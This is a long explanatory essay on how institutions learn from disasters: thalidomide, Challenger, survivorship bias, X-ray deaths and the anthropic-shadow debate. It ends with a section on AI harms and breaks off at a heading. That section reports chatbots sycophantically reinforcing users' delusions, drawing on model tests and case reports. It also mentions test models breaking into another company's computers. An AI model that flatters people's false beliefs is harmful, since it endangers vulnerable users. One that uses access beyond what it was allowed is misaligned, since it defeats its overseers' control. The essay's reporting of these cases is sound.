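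One reason is that thalidomide does its damage in a very short period, 20 to 36 days after fertilisation (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). A woman who took the pill a few weeks later could have a healthy baby, so many doctors saw mothers who had used it without harm. Mothers whose babies were harmed had to remember, at the birth, a pill they might have taken before they knew they were pregnant. The earlier trials were little help because almost none of the participants were in early pregnancy. According to The Conversation, the trials included healthy adults, nursing mothers, children and patients with anxiety, none of whom could have revealed the danger.

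Doctors eventually noticed because most of them had never seen this injury before. Many of the babies had hands or feet attached almost directly to the body. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that this type of malformation affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, or 17 in every 10,000, while other malformations had not become more common.

Thalidomide probably caused miscarriages too, but nobody knows how many. An extra 17 miscarriages in every 10,000 pregnancies would have been almost impossible to detect. If 15% of pregnancies ordinarily end in miscarriage, there will be about 1,500 in every 10,000, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 36. For the same reason, a new cause of a common cancer can go unnoticed for decades.

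Someone still has to connect an unusual injury to its cause, and two doctors did this independently for thalidomide. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, suspected the drug in 1961 after attending three births of malformed babies and going through the mothers' records. In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz went door to door questioning families. He first suspected thalidomide on 11 November 1961 and telephoned its manufacturer, Grünenthal, with a warning five days later. The company withdrew the drug after ten more days of argument, a decision Lenz attributed largely to press reports. It stayed on sale for months in several other countries, including Canada, Italy and Japan.

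| | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Thalidomide |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Kidney failure within weeks | Malformations visible at birth |
| From first sales to public alarm | About five weeks | About four years |
| Known victims | 105 to 107 deaths | More than 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy |
| Resulting US law | 1938: companies must show a new drug is safe before selling it | 1962: they must also show that it works, under stricter rules for trials |

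The contrast is partly due to scale. Massengill shipped 240 gallons within one country, whereas Grünenthal and its partners sold thalidomide in 46 countries. But most of the later victims would never have been exposed if someone had connected thalidomide with the first few malformed babies.

### Who bears the cost, and who can act

In both cases, the people who controlled the product were not the people it hurt. Massengill's owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." Grünenthal denied for years that its drug caused malformations. It eventually paid 110 million marks to a foundation for victims, but Vargesson notes that nobody successfully prosecuted the company or any individual. A seller in this position earns money from every month of delay, while its customers bear the harm. Orville Wright, by contrast, had a strong reason to fix his propellers after Fort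 Myer, because he was going to fly again himself.

Courts and regulators can change a company's incentives, but only if the law lets them. In 1937 it was legal to sell a poisonous medicine without testing it. The FDA could seize Massengill's elixir only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Ballentine explains that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to ensure the drug was recovered. Lenz had even less power in 1961, when he had the evidence but could only telephone the manufacturer and try to persuade it.

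Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drug applications at the FDA, was in a much better position. Under a 1938 law, companies needed the agency's approval before selling a new drug. She already had reports that thalidomide damaged patients' nerves, and she worried about its effects in pregnancy. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that the doctor Leslie Florence had written to the *British Medical Journal* about patients whose hands and feet had gone numb after months on the drug. Nerve damage was not the injury that made thalidomide infamous, but it gave Kelsey a reason to keep asking for better evidence until news of the malformations arrived.

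The protection had a large gap because the 1938 law did not control trials in the same way. The American distributor sent out millions of pills for what it called clinical trials, and *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that about 20,000 Americans took the drug. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* estimates that there were 17 affected births in the United States, some of them to women who had obtained the drug abroad. There were far more in Europe, and a good part of the difference is due to what Americans had learned from the elixir. Germany had not acted on that lesson and had no state control of drugs until 1961, 24 years after the elixir deaths.

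In both American cases, a disaster helped to pass a bill that was already before Congress, and the bill only partly addressed the disaster. The bill that became the 1938 act had been stuck there for five years, according to the FDA, and after the elixir deaths Congress added a requirement to show that new drugs were safe. Senator Estes Kefauver began the hearings that led to the 1962 law because he was concerned about drug prices and marketing. This helps to explain why the law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The law's controls on drug trials were more relevant.

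Even when a lesson is well known, people who haven't heard it can still be hurt. Doctors now use thalidomide successfully against leprosy and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict checks that patients are not pregnant. In Brazil, however, some leprosy patients have shared their pills with people who did not know the danger, and more children have been born with the same injuries.

### Do organisations learn more from failure?

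These histories suggest that institutions learn from disasters, but two cases cannot show how often they do. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tried to measure this in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a study of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They chose this industry because it is young, failures are common, and a launch either succeeds or fails.

strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* describes the data as more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Madsen and Desai used a statistical model to estimate how the chance of failure on the next launch depended on an organisation's past failures and successes. Organisations with more failures behind them were less likely to fail again, and past successes did little to help. The model also estimated how fast the knowledge faded. After a year, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned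 from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held for five years, 56% of the first kind of knowledge would remain and less than 1% of the second.

This method can show learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among several that predict each outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. If a long series of random launches is grouped by the number of earlier failures, each group is a run of successes that ends with one failure, because that failure moves the next launch into a new group. The failure therefore always comes when the number of past successes is the highest in its group. In the model, this pattern looks like evidence that successes make failure more likely and that each new failure makes it less likely. In the paper's test on 1,000 sets of random data, the analysis nearly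 always produced a "significant" result.

The same paper examined American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. The standard method gave strong evidence of learning from patients' deaths, but it showed an effect about twice as strong in simulated data in which deaths occurred at random. A better method is to test whether a death changes the outcomes of the next few operations at the same hospital. Across more than 111,000 transplants, this test showed no sign that a death improved those outcomes. If anything, when a patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient was slightly more likely to die within a day too.

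This makes the figures of 89% and 34% much less secure than they look, though it does not refute the rocket study, which differs in some details. It also does not prove that surgeons learn nothing, because a lesson may take months to put into practice, and a hospital going through a bad period will have several deaths close together. For the launch industry as a whole, *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) put the failure rate at more than 5% per launch and found no significant improvement in fifty years. Organisations may have learned a lot about each rocket and then had to start again with a new design.

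Desai and Madsen (2022) returned to the subject in *Take Your Time?*, which examined the time between launches up to 2017. Launching more often generally improved performance, presumably because people forget less between attempts. But a slower pace was better for new or complex launches and for those that followed a recent failure. This fits the latency arithmetic, in which quick repetition helps only if people can understand the last result before they act again.

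### Why near misses can make people bolder

In 2002, insulating foam came off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. A few months later, foam came off the shuttle Columbia in the same way, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai attributed the difference to people having counted the first flight as a success.

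Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this explanation with experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They distinguished the statistical risk, which a person can calculate, from the risk the person feels. In one experiment, they gave all participants the same data about past failures but told only one group about near misses. That group made riskier choices. Its members tended to treat the near misses as successes rather than as evidence that the danger was real, and so felt safer.

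In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and oil spills. They found that people who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took fewer precautions next time, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more. Near misses are therefore useful to an organisation only if somebody works out how close they came to disaster and tells the people making the next decision.

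### Normalisation of deviance

If near misses continue, an organisation can come to regard them as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, which was a departure from the design. But each shuttle came back safely, so managers and engineers gradually accepted some damage as normal.

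The night before Challenger's last launch was unusually cold, and the rubber seals in its boosters worked less well in the cold. A few engineers at the booster manufacturer warned against launching, but the pressure on their company and on NASA to go ahead was too strong. The shuttle program had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the statistical rule of three, that record could not rule out a fatal risk as high as about one in eight per flight.

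In this account, each decision differed only slightly from the one before, which had turned out well, so nobody had to knowingly break a rule or want to risk the crew's lives. Such gradual change is harder to correct than simple recklessness, because people who compare today's practice with last month's see almost no difference. They should compare it with the original limit and the reasons for that limit.

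### Lessons that organisations fail to learn

*Unsafe at any AUC*, the 2026 paper that applies Ralph Nader's criticism of the car industry to AI, places Challenger among many disasters whose hazards were well known beforehand. It identifies six habits that keep organisations from acting on what they know:

- They underestimate risk, often because nobody combines what different teams know.
- They reward growth and fast delivery more than safety. Boeing argued to regulators that a system on its 737 MAX airliner was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways.
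- They are always in a hurry. The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and later lost it.
- They discourage bad news. When a test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later the bank collapsed.
- They assume that a system made of safe parts must be safe.
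- They blame the operator or user who was closest to the accident.

The paper finds the same habits in AI companies. Developers may treat a good score on a safety test as proof that a product is safe. Safety reviewers may have no power to stop a release. Appointing an official critic will not fix this, because in experiments, people largely discount a colleague whose job is to disagree. Critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over the decision.

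One practice from large technology companies gives them some of that influence. Engineers who keep online services running often use an *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure allowed over a given period. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a service uses up its budget, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can usually override the limit, but they have to justify doing so. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide after each small failure that slightly more failure is acceptable. The practice works partly because downtime costs the company money. According to the paper, the pressure may have to come from regulators when the harms fall on other people.

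The paper's advice about giving critics real power is convincing, and so is its account of Challenger. Its account of Chernobyl is too kind to the operators. It says they had not departed from procedure, but they changed the test as they went along. A larger weakness is that the paper takes its lessons from organisations that had already failed, while observing that the same habits are widespread in the technology industry, where most companies have never had a disaster. Measuring how dangerous each habit is would require comparing companies that suffered disasters with similar ones that did not.

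## How does survivorship distort the record?

To judge how dangerous a habit or a machine is, we have to compare cases that ended badly with similar ones that did not, but historical records rarely include a fair sample of both. *Survivorship bias* is error from studying only the people, projects or societies that lasted long enough to leave a record. Memorials and newspapers add other errors, because their writers choose which victims to mention. The past can look safer or more dangerous than it was, depending on who is missing.

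### The planes that did not come back

The usual example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular story, American officers noticed that returning bombers had many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they planned to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to armour the engines, because planes hit there had not come back.

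In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour. But W. Allen Wallis, who also worked in the group, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had devised methods for finding the parts that really were vulnerable. In *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, Liu (2025) traced the familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, who made up the dots around 2005 for his talks at web conferences.

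The mathematics is better than the legend. In a hypothetical example from Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, 400 bombers leave and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down all the missing planes, and that a hit is equally dangerous however many came before it. If a plane survives each hit with probability *q*, the 29 planes that returned with two hits are only a fraction *q*² of all those that took two. Dividing 29 by *q*² therefore gives the full number, including the planes nobody saw again. Doing this for every group must account for all 160 planes that took any hits:

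68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160.

The solution is about 0.85, so a hit brings a plane down about 15% of the time.

To find the weak parts, Wald compared each part's share of the holes in returning planes with its share of the surface, which is the share of hits it would take if hits fell evenly. The chance of surviving a hit to a given part is the overall chance of surviving a hit, 0.85, multiplied by the part's share of the holes and divided by its share of the surface.

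| Part | Share of surface | Share of holes in returning planes | Chance that a hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The returning planes had twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines, but a hit on an engine was about eight times as likely to be fatal.

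Nobody could have worked this out from the returning planes alone. Suppose none of them has a hole in the tail. The enemy may never hit tails, or every hit there may be fatal. Wald pointed out that both explanations fit the data, and that analysts need outside information to choose between them, such as how widely the enemy's guns scatter their shots or where dummy bullets land when fired at a plane. Correcting for survivorship bias nearly always requires information from outside the group of survivors.

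### Who leaves a record

People who fail early leave few records. The Wright brothers could learn from Otto Lilienthal partly because he survived about 2,000 glides and published his measurements. An experimenter who died on his first glide would have had none to publish. A history based on papers and patents therefore tends to undercount failures, which makes a technology look safer and easier than it was.

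Even good work can nearly disappear, as Wald's did. He died in a plane crash in India in 1950. Around 1980, Wallis found a large box of the group's papers while moving out of his house and gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses. According to Casselman, DePoy read everything and decided that only Wald's memoranda were worth keeping. CNA (1980), which published them, notes that analysts had used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, but the work had never appeared outside official circles. Some other copies existed, but if Wallis had thrown the box away, the best-known example of survivorship bias would have been much harder to check.

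Memorials have a different gap, since they list the dead but not how many people ran the same risk. A hundred names could mean one death in every ten workers or one in every thousand, so Kemerink and colleagues had to estimate the number of early X-ray users before they could assess the risk. An early count, such as Hesse's 1911 study of X-ray cancers, also makes a slow disease look rarer and faster to develop than it is.

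The people who compile a memorial also choose whom to include. The German book of honour for radiation victims was for people who died helping to advance the field, so it left out patients. Of the 391 victims whose sex Kemerink and colleagues could establish, only 21 were women. That may reflect who did the work or whose deaths colleagues thought worth recording, and nobody can tell which from the book alone.

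### Inventors, workers and patients

Lists of inventors killed by their own inventions can obscure the harm to other people, because they suggest that inventors are usually the ones harmed by their mistakes. *Five Inventors Killed By Their Own Creations* (Futterman, 2022) begins with Jean-François Pilâtre de Rozier, who died in 1785 trying to cross the English Channel in a balloon of his own design. It also mentions Marie Curie and Thomas Andrews, the principal designer of the *Titanic*, who died along with about 1,500 other people when the ship sank. Thomas Midgley, by contrast, recovered from his lead poisoning in Miami, while men who made his additive in bulk died.

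The language of memorials can also hide what went wrong. *Dr. Mihran K. Kassabian* (1910), an obituary of the Philadelphia radiologist who had concealed his injuries, describes his life as "a sacrifice on the altar of science". Calling a death a sacrifice makes it sound chosen and necessary, and discourages readers from asking whether a lead screen would have prevented it.

Harmed patients are more likely to appear in the historical record if they sued. *The great Galway x rays case 1904* reconstructs Ireland's first negligence trial over medical X-rays from daily reports in a local newspaper, the *Galway Express*. Historians would have far more trouble finding a patient who did not sue, or whose case the newspapers ignored.

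Newspapers can also make a technology look too dangerous. In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* (1898), a Denver doctor named Stover complained that patients' fear of X-ray burns was seriously hampering surgeons. He blamed a lurid New York story about a young woman who had lost the hair on one side of her head, and days of local coverage of an operator's burned hands. Readers knew about these two injuries but not how many people had been X-rayed without harm, so he had a point. But he was discussing the risk to patients, and operators faced a much greater one. Many of their worst injuries had not yet appeared.

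### People who go first are unusual

The first people to try something dangerous tend to be less cautious than those who wait. William Levy sat through fourteen hours of X-rays in a day after being warned not to. Injuries to people like him make the risk to an ordinary user look greater than it is.

Survivorship can also make a technology appear to get safer when it hasn't. Suppose a machine kills 1% of its careful users and 10% of its reckless ones. If half of the first users are reckless, the death rate is 5.5%. If only one in twenty later users is reckless, the rate falls to about 1.5%, even though neither the machine nor anyone's habits have changed. This could explain some of the fall in deaths among X-ray workers after 1896, though later workers also had better equipment and shorter exposures.

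Pioneers can be more robust than the people who later use a technology. Air forces choose fit young people as test pilots, so a cabin pressure that test pilots tolerate may harm an elderly passenger. It helps to know whether pioneers were more careless or more robust than average before using their injuries to predict what will happen to other people.

### The electrical deaths that radiologists forgot

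X-ray machines also electrocuted people. In 2013, researchers published a count of 51 fatal accidents and 62 serious but non-fatal ones, which they had found by searching digitised newspapers, journals, books and court reports. Most happened between 1920 and 1940.

Early X-ray machines had bare high-voltage wires. Everyone who used them got a shock at some point, but most generators were too weak to kill. After 1907 manufacturers gradually replaced these generators with transformers, which could deliver much more current. William Coolidge's tube of 1913 greatly reduced radiation doses, but it could also handle larger currents. Manufacturers built more powerful transformers to go with it, which made the electrical danger worse.

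The 51 dead included 24 doctors, 15 patients, nine helpers such as nurses and technicians, and three people making repairs. Three of the patients were children, one of them a six-year-old boy who put his hand into an X-ray machine for fitting shoes. Only nine of the dead are in the German book of honour. Even if all nine were staff, the book leaves out about three-quarters of the doctors, helpers and repairers who died this way.

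The researchers think they missed many accidents, because so many of those they found appeared in only one source. Ecologists have a rule for this situation, which the statistician Anne Chao devised. The number of unseen cases is at least roughly

(cases seen once)² ÷ (2 × cases seen twice).

Of the 62 accidents that people survived, 49 appeared in a single source, so at most 13 appeared in exactly two. The rule then gives at least 49² ÷ 26, or about 92 missing accidents. For the deaths, with 17 in one source and at most 34 in two, it gives only about four. These figures are rough, because the rule assumes that sources report accidents independently, and newspapers copy one another. But the difference makes sense, since a death is harder to keep quiet than a bad shock. In 1933 a writer named Grossmann knew of 26 accidents. Newspapers had reported only five of them, which he blamed on a reluctance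 to publicise accidents.

X-ray machines became safer partly because an electric shock killed Jaugeas, a well-known French radiologist, in 1919. The profession then began to treat shocks as a serious problem. Manufacturers introduced insulated high-voltage cables shortly before 1930, and by 1935 nearly all new machines were shockproof, although hospitals were still replacing old ones in the 1940s. This success probably helps to explain why the deaths are so obscure, since radiologists had no practical reason to remember a danger that their machines no longer posed. Histories that rely on what a profession remembers will therefore undercount such deaths.

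### Humanity's clean record

Humanity has survived every technology so far, from fire to nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence that it will survive the next one, even if the record is complete. Only technologies that could have killed everyone count as trials, because surviving a technology like the bicycle is no evidence that humanity can survive a more dangerous one. If there have been three such trials, an exact version of the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of extinction from each at 63%.

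Even a longer record can still be too short to rule out a high risk. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If each year is treated as a separate trial, that record is still consistent with a risk of about 3.7% a year, which would make the chance of a nuclear attack within the next century about 98%. The true risk may be far lower, but the record is not long enough to show that.

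Some researchers think survivorship distorts the record further, because a technology or natural disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it.

### The anthropic shadow

The *anthropic shadow* is the proposed underestimate of a catastrophe's frequency because observers exist only where none has wiped them out. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, introduced it with a simple model of one period of history. A catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, happens in that period with probability *P*. If it happens, humans survive with probability *Q*. There are three possible outcomes:

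- There is no catastrophe, with probability 1 − *P*, and observers exist afterwards.
- There is a catastrophe and humans survive it, with probability *PQ*, and observers exist afterwards.
- There is a catastrophe and everyone dies, with probability *P*(1 − *Q*), so nobody looks back.

Observers exist in the first two cases, which have a combined probability of 1 − *P* + *PQ*. The chance that they find a catastrophe in their past is therefore

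*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

With *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Observers would then remain on 550 planets, 50 of which had an eruption in their past. The real chance of an eruption was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It is about 50 when the survival chance is 1%, and it grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. They concluded that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone.

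Ćirković had used an earlier version of the model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). He asked whether humans were extraordinarily lucky that catastrophes such as the asteroid impact 65 million years ago suited their evolution so well. He answered that observers can only find catastrophes that allowed them to exist.

The anthropic shadow should matter most for dangers whose frequency people estimate from traces on Earth. For example, nobody will find the crater of a 100-kilometre object that struck in the last million years, because nobody would have lived to look for it. On this view, the absence of such a crater is no reason to think that such objects are rare.

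The same reasoning casts doubt on a well-known argument about particle accelerators. Some physicists had wondered whether high-energy collisions could make empty space collapse into a different state, which would destroy the Earth and much else. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without causing such a collapse. Ćirković and colleagues objected that this should provide "no comfort", since observers would find an intact Earth no matter how often these collapses happened.

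Tegmark and Bostrom had raised the same objection in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) and proposed a way around it. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, almost all civilisations would arise early, before one struck. But the Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They combined this date with a model of when planets form and concluded with 95% confidence that such catastrophes are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart.

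### What survivors can conclude

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that none of these corrections is needed. He accepts that survivors should expect to find the 9% figure if they already know that the true chance is 50%. But real survivors do not know the true chance, and he thinks the relevant question is what they should infer about it from what they found.

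An example with numbers shows why this matters. Take a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50% in each period, and a million calmer ones, where it is one in eleven. On both kinds, life survives an eruption one time in ten. After eleven periods the totals are roughly these:

| | Dangerous planets | Calmer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still have observers | 1,400 | 391,000 |
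| Have observers who find exactly one eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

Observers who find one eruption in eleven periods have seen a frequency of 9%. If they multiply it by 5.5 and conclude that they live on a dangerous planet, they will usually be wrong. Survivors on dangerous planets are more likely to have this record (39% do, against 10% on the calmer planets), but there are so few of them that about 70 out of 71 observers with this record are on a calmer planet, where the observed frequency is the true one.

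Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes a similar mistake by looking only at a test result and forgetting how rare the disease is. A record with few eruptions is weaker evidence of safety once survivors take into account that they had to survive to see it. But their survival is also evidence of safety, and the two effects cancel out.

The algebra leads to the same result. The probability of *k* eruptions in *n* periods, with life surviving them all, is

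(number of ways to arrange them) × *P*ᵏ × (1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *Q*ᵏ.

Survival enters only through *Q*ᵏ, which does not contain *P*. Once people know how many eruptions there were, having survived them cannot change their estimate of how often eruptions happen. The best-fitting value of *P* is the observed frequency, *k*/*n*, as it is for a tossed coin. The formula that Ćirković and colleagues give later in their paper for a series of disasters separates in the same way.

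### Does it matter that nobody could have seen otherwise?

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that survivors were bound to find themselves alive, so their survival proves nothing. In a familiar comparison, a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns nothing about smaller ones. Thomas answers that if she knows someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that alone does not make her catch uninformative.

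He makes a similar point about diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about whether the diet is healthy, because he would probably have found some even if it weren't. If he had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be impressive. The two results differ as evidence because of how he chose the people, even though all ten are survivors in both cases.

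Thomas applies this to eruptions by imagining an observer on Mars who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She studies Earth's geology and finds the same eruptions that people on Earth find. She can treat life's long survival on Earth as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. An observer on Earth has the same facts, except that he knows he is the one on Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why that should make his estimate different from hers.

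A bomber pilot who has returned from thirty missions can reasonably conclude that fewer than half of missions are fatal, because if half were, his chance of surviving thirty would be less than one in a billion. His reasoning holds even though a dead pilot could not have done the calculation. A historian who interviews only pilots who returned from thirty missions cannot draw the same conclusion, because she chose them for having survived.

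Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence counts as evidence, so counting planets doesn't fully settle the dispute for humans, who have only one planet to go by. Suppose Jacob doesn't yet know who he is, and thinks the world contains either 10 people or 100. He then learns that he is Jacob. The chance of that was one in ten in the small world and one in a hundred in the large one, so he should now lean towards the small one. Fatal catastrophes lead to fewer people, so the same reasoning can make them seem more likely. Thomas thinks people should trust ordinary reasoning about chances and not let it depend on what someone in Jacob's strange position would believe, though he acknowledges that this is controversial.

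His conclusion seems right to the extent that anyone would accept the same reasoning from the Martian or the pilot. It also affects estimates of risk. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the natural risk of human extinction from the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. Survival for that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that this evidence might be much weaker if humans needed most of that time to become able to study their own past. Thomas replies that they take for granted that humans survived long enough to do so, when that survival is the main evidence. Applying the same approach to Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, he found that cosmic catastrophes are typically at least 4.5 billion years apart, a more reassuring figure than theirs. Hut and Rees would also have been justified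 in counting the Earth's survival as evidence.

None of this supports the argument that humanity will survive its next technology. Thomas's result requires a long record of a danger whose probability stays constant, as with asteroids and volcanoes. A new technology has no record. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, for example, is not evidence about whether it can survive with them. Ćirković and colleagues disagree with Thomas about natural disasters, but they also say that deep history is generally little help in assessing dangers people create, including nuclear war and artificial intelligence.

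### Evidence that does not depend on survival

However the dispute about the anthropic shadow ends, scientists can get some evidence by looking beyond the Earth's own past. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, where an explosion would not kill the people counting. They can also count asteroids that pass near the Earth now instead of relying on old craters. The Moon keeps its craters much better than the Earth does, but scientists cannot date many of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

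Physical reasoning is another way to estimate a risk without relying on a complete historical record. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a black hole will hit the Earth because they know roughly which objects are nearby and how they move. Engineers can often do the same for the dangers of a machine. A current of about 50 milliamperes from the left hand to the feet for ten seconds has about a 5% chance of making the heart quiver instead of pumping, and at 80 milliamperes the chance is about 50%. Many X-ray machines around 1930 were rated at 10 to 50 milliamperes and could deliver several times as much in a short circuit. Someone with those figures could have known, without counting deaths, that the machines were deadly.

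Near misses are useful too, but some are still subject to survivorship bias. A near miss with a 90% chance of killing everyone is the kind of event Ćirković and colleagues model, so anyone who accepts the anthropic shadow will expect survivors to find too few of them. Small failures are safer evidence because people would have been there to record them either way.

X-ray operators had many small failures to learn from, since they got painful shocks for years before the machines became powerful enough to kill them regularly. In 1913 the radiologist Heinrich Albers-Schönberg warned that shocks from the machines could certainly injure doctors and patients, although he knew of no case in which they had. At least one person had already died from such a shock, in 1906.

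## What harms has AI caused so far, and what changed afterwards?

AI products have injured and killed people. Families and doctors have linked chatbots to delusions and suicides, and self-driving cars have hit pedestrians. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, which injured nobody but alarmed governments. Responses to these harms have ranged from new app settings to the end of a business. Their severity has depended less on the number of victims than on whether anyone could show what the AI had done.

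### Delusions and flattering chatbots

*Psychosis* is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (firmly held false beliefs). Around 2025 journalists began writing about "AI psychosis", in which someone develops delusions, or has existing ones worsen, during long conversations with a chatbot. The term is not a medical diagnosis. Its critics object that nobody has proved chatbots cause psychosis and that the term leaves out other harms, such as emotional dependence, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"*.

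Joseph Weizenbaum built the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s. It did little more than turn a user's statements into questions, but in 1976 he warned that brief use of it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Modern chatbots are far more convincing. They also tend to flatter users and agree with them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A sycophantic chatbot supports a user's delusions, whereas a therapist would gently question them while still supporting the patient.

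Researchers in London tested eight language models by playing a user who was losing touch with reality. They ran 16 scenarios of 12 messages each with every model. The user's delusions were obvious in half the scenarios and only hinted at in the rest. Every model encouraged the delusions at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did the least harm and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most. In April 2026 the McGill article's author repeated one scenario with newer versions of both. Claude broke off and gave him a crisis line, while Gemini went on helping with a plan that a clinician would have recognised as possibly suicidal. These tests show that chatbots can give dangerous replies, but not that the replies make anyone ill, because no patients took part.

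In a 2025 case report, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot had assured her she was not crazy. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. They could find only patients whose records mentioned chatbots, so they probably missed others.

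### Anthony Tan's psychosis

In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, the technology entrepreneur Anthony Tan describes his own case, which happened even though he had written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions.

Tan began discussing philosophy with ChatGPT in September 2024. He wanted to develop a moral theory that people and machines could share, and the chatbot's replies praised every connection he made. He was soon spending one to two hours a day on the project and felt essential to humanity's survival. He told his friends little about it because he wanted to perfect the ideas first. By December he believed the world might be a simulation and that intelligence agencies were watching him. A friend and his roommate persuaded him to go to hospital, where he thought a robotic therapy cat was plotting to kill another patient. He went home after about three weeks, once he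 had begun to sleep again.

Tan's breakdown had other possible causes besides ChatGPT. He had exams coming up, had not slept for a few days and had taken cannabis to help him sleep. He had also had a similar but milder breakdown before. Keith Sakata, a Californian psychiatrist who saw twelve AI-related cases in 2025, calls long chatbot use a trigger of psychosis, not its cause. He points out that delusions follow the culture of their time, so patients who would once have feared the CIA now believe an AI has chosen them.

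Tan accepts much of this, but he notes that his conversations with ChatGPT had been changing his beliefs for months before the other triggers appeared, and that his delusions came directly from those conversations. That is good evidence that ChatGPT shaped his illness, but it doesn't show whether he would have stayed well without it. For prevention, though, the difference between a trigger and a cause matters less than Sakata's phrase suggests, because a vulnerable person may never fall ill without a trigger. Tan compares the missing warning to the one on cigarettes: "Not everyone who smokes gets cancer, but at least everyone gets the warning."

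Previous illness does not explain every case. Allan Brooks, a father in Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to help explain the number pi to his son. Within weeks, its replies had convinced him that he had discovered a threat to the world's financial security, and he was trying to warn Canadian security agencies. He stopped believing in the threat after a different chatbot told him the claims were false.

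### Why the cause is hard to prove

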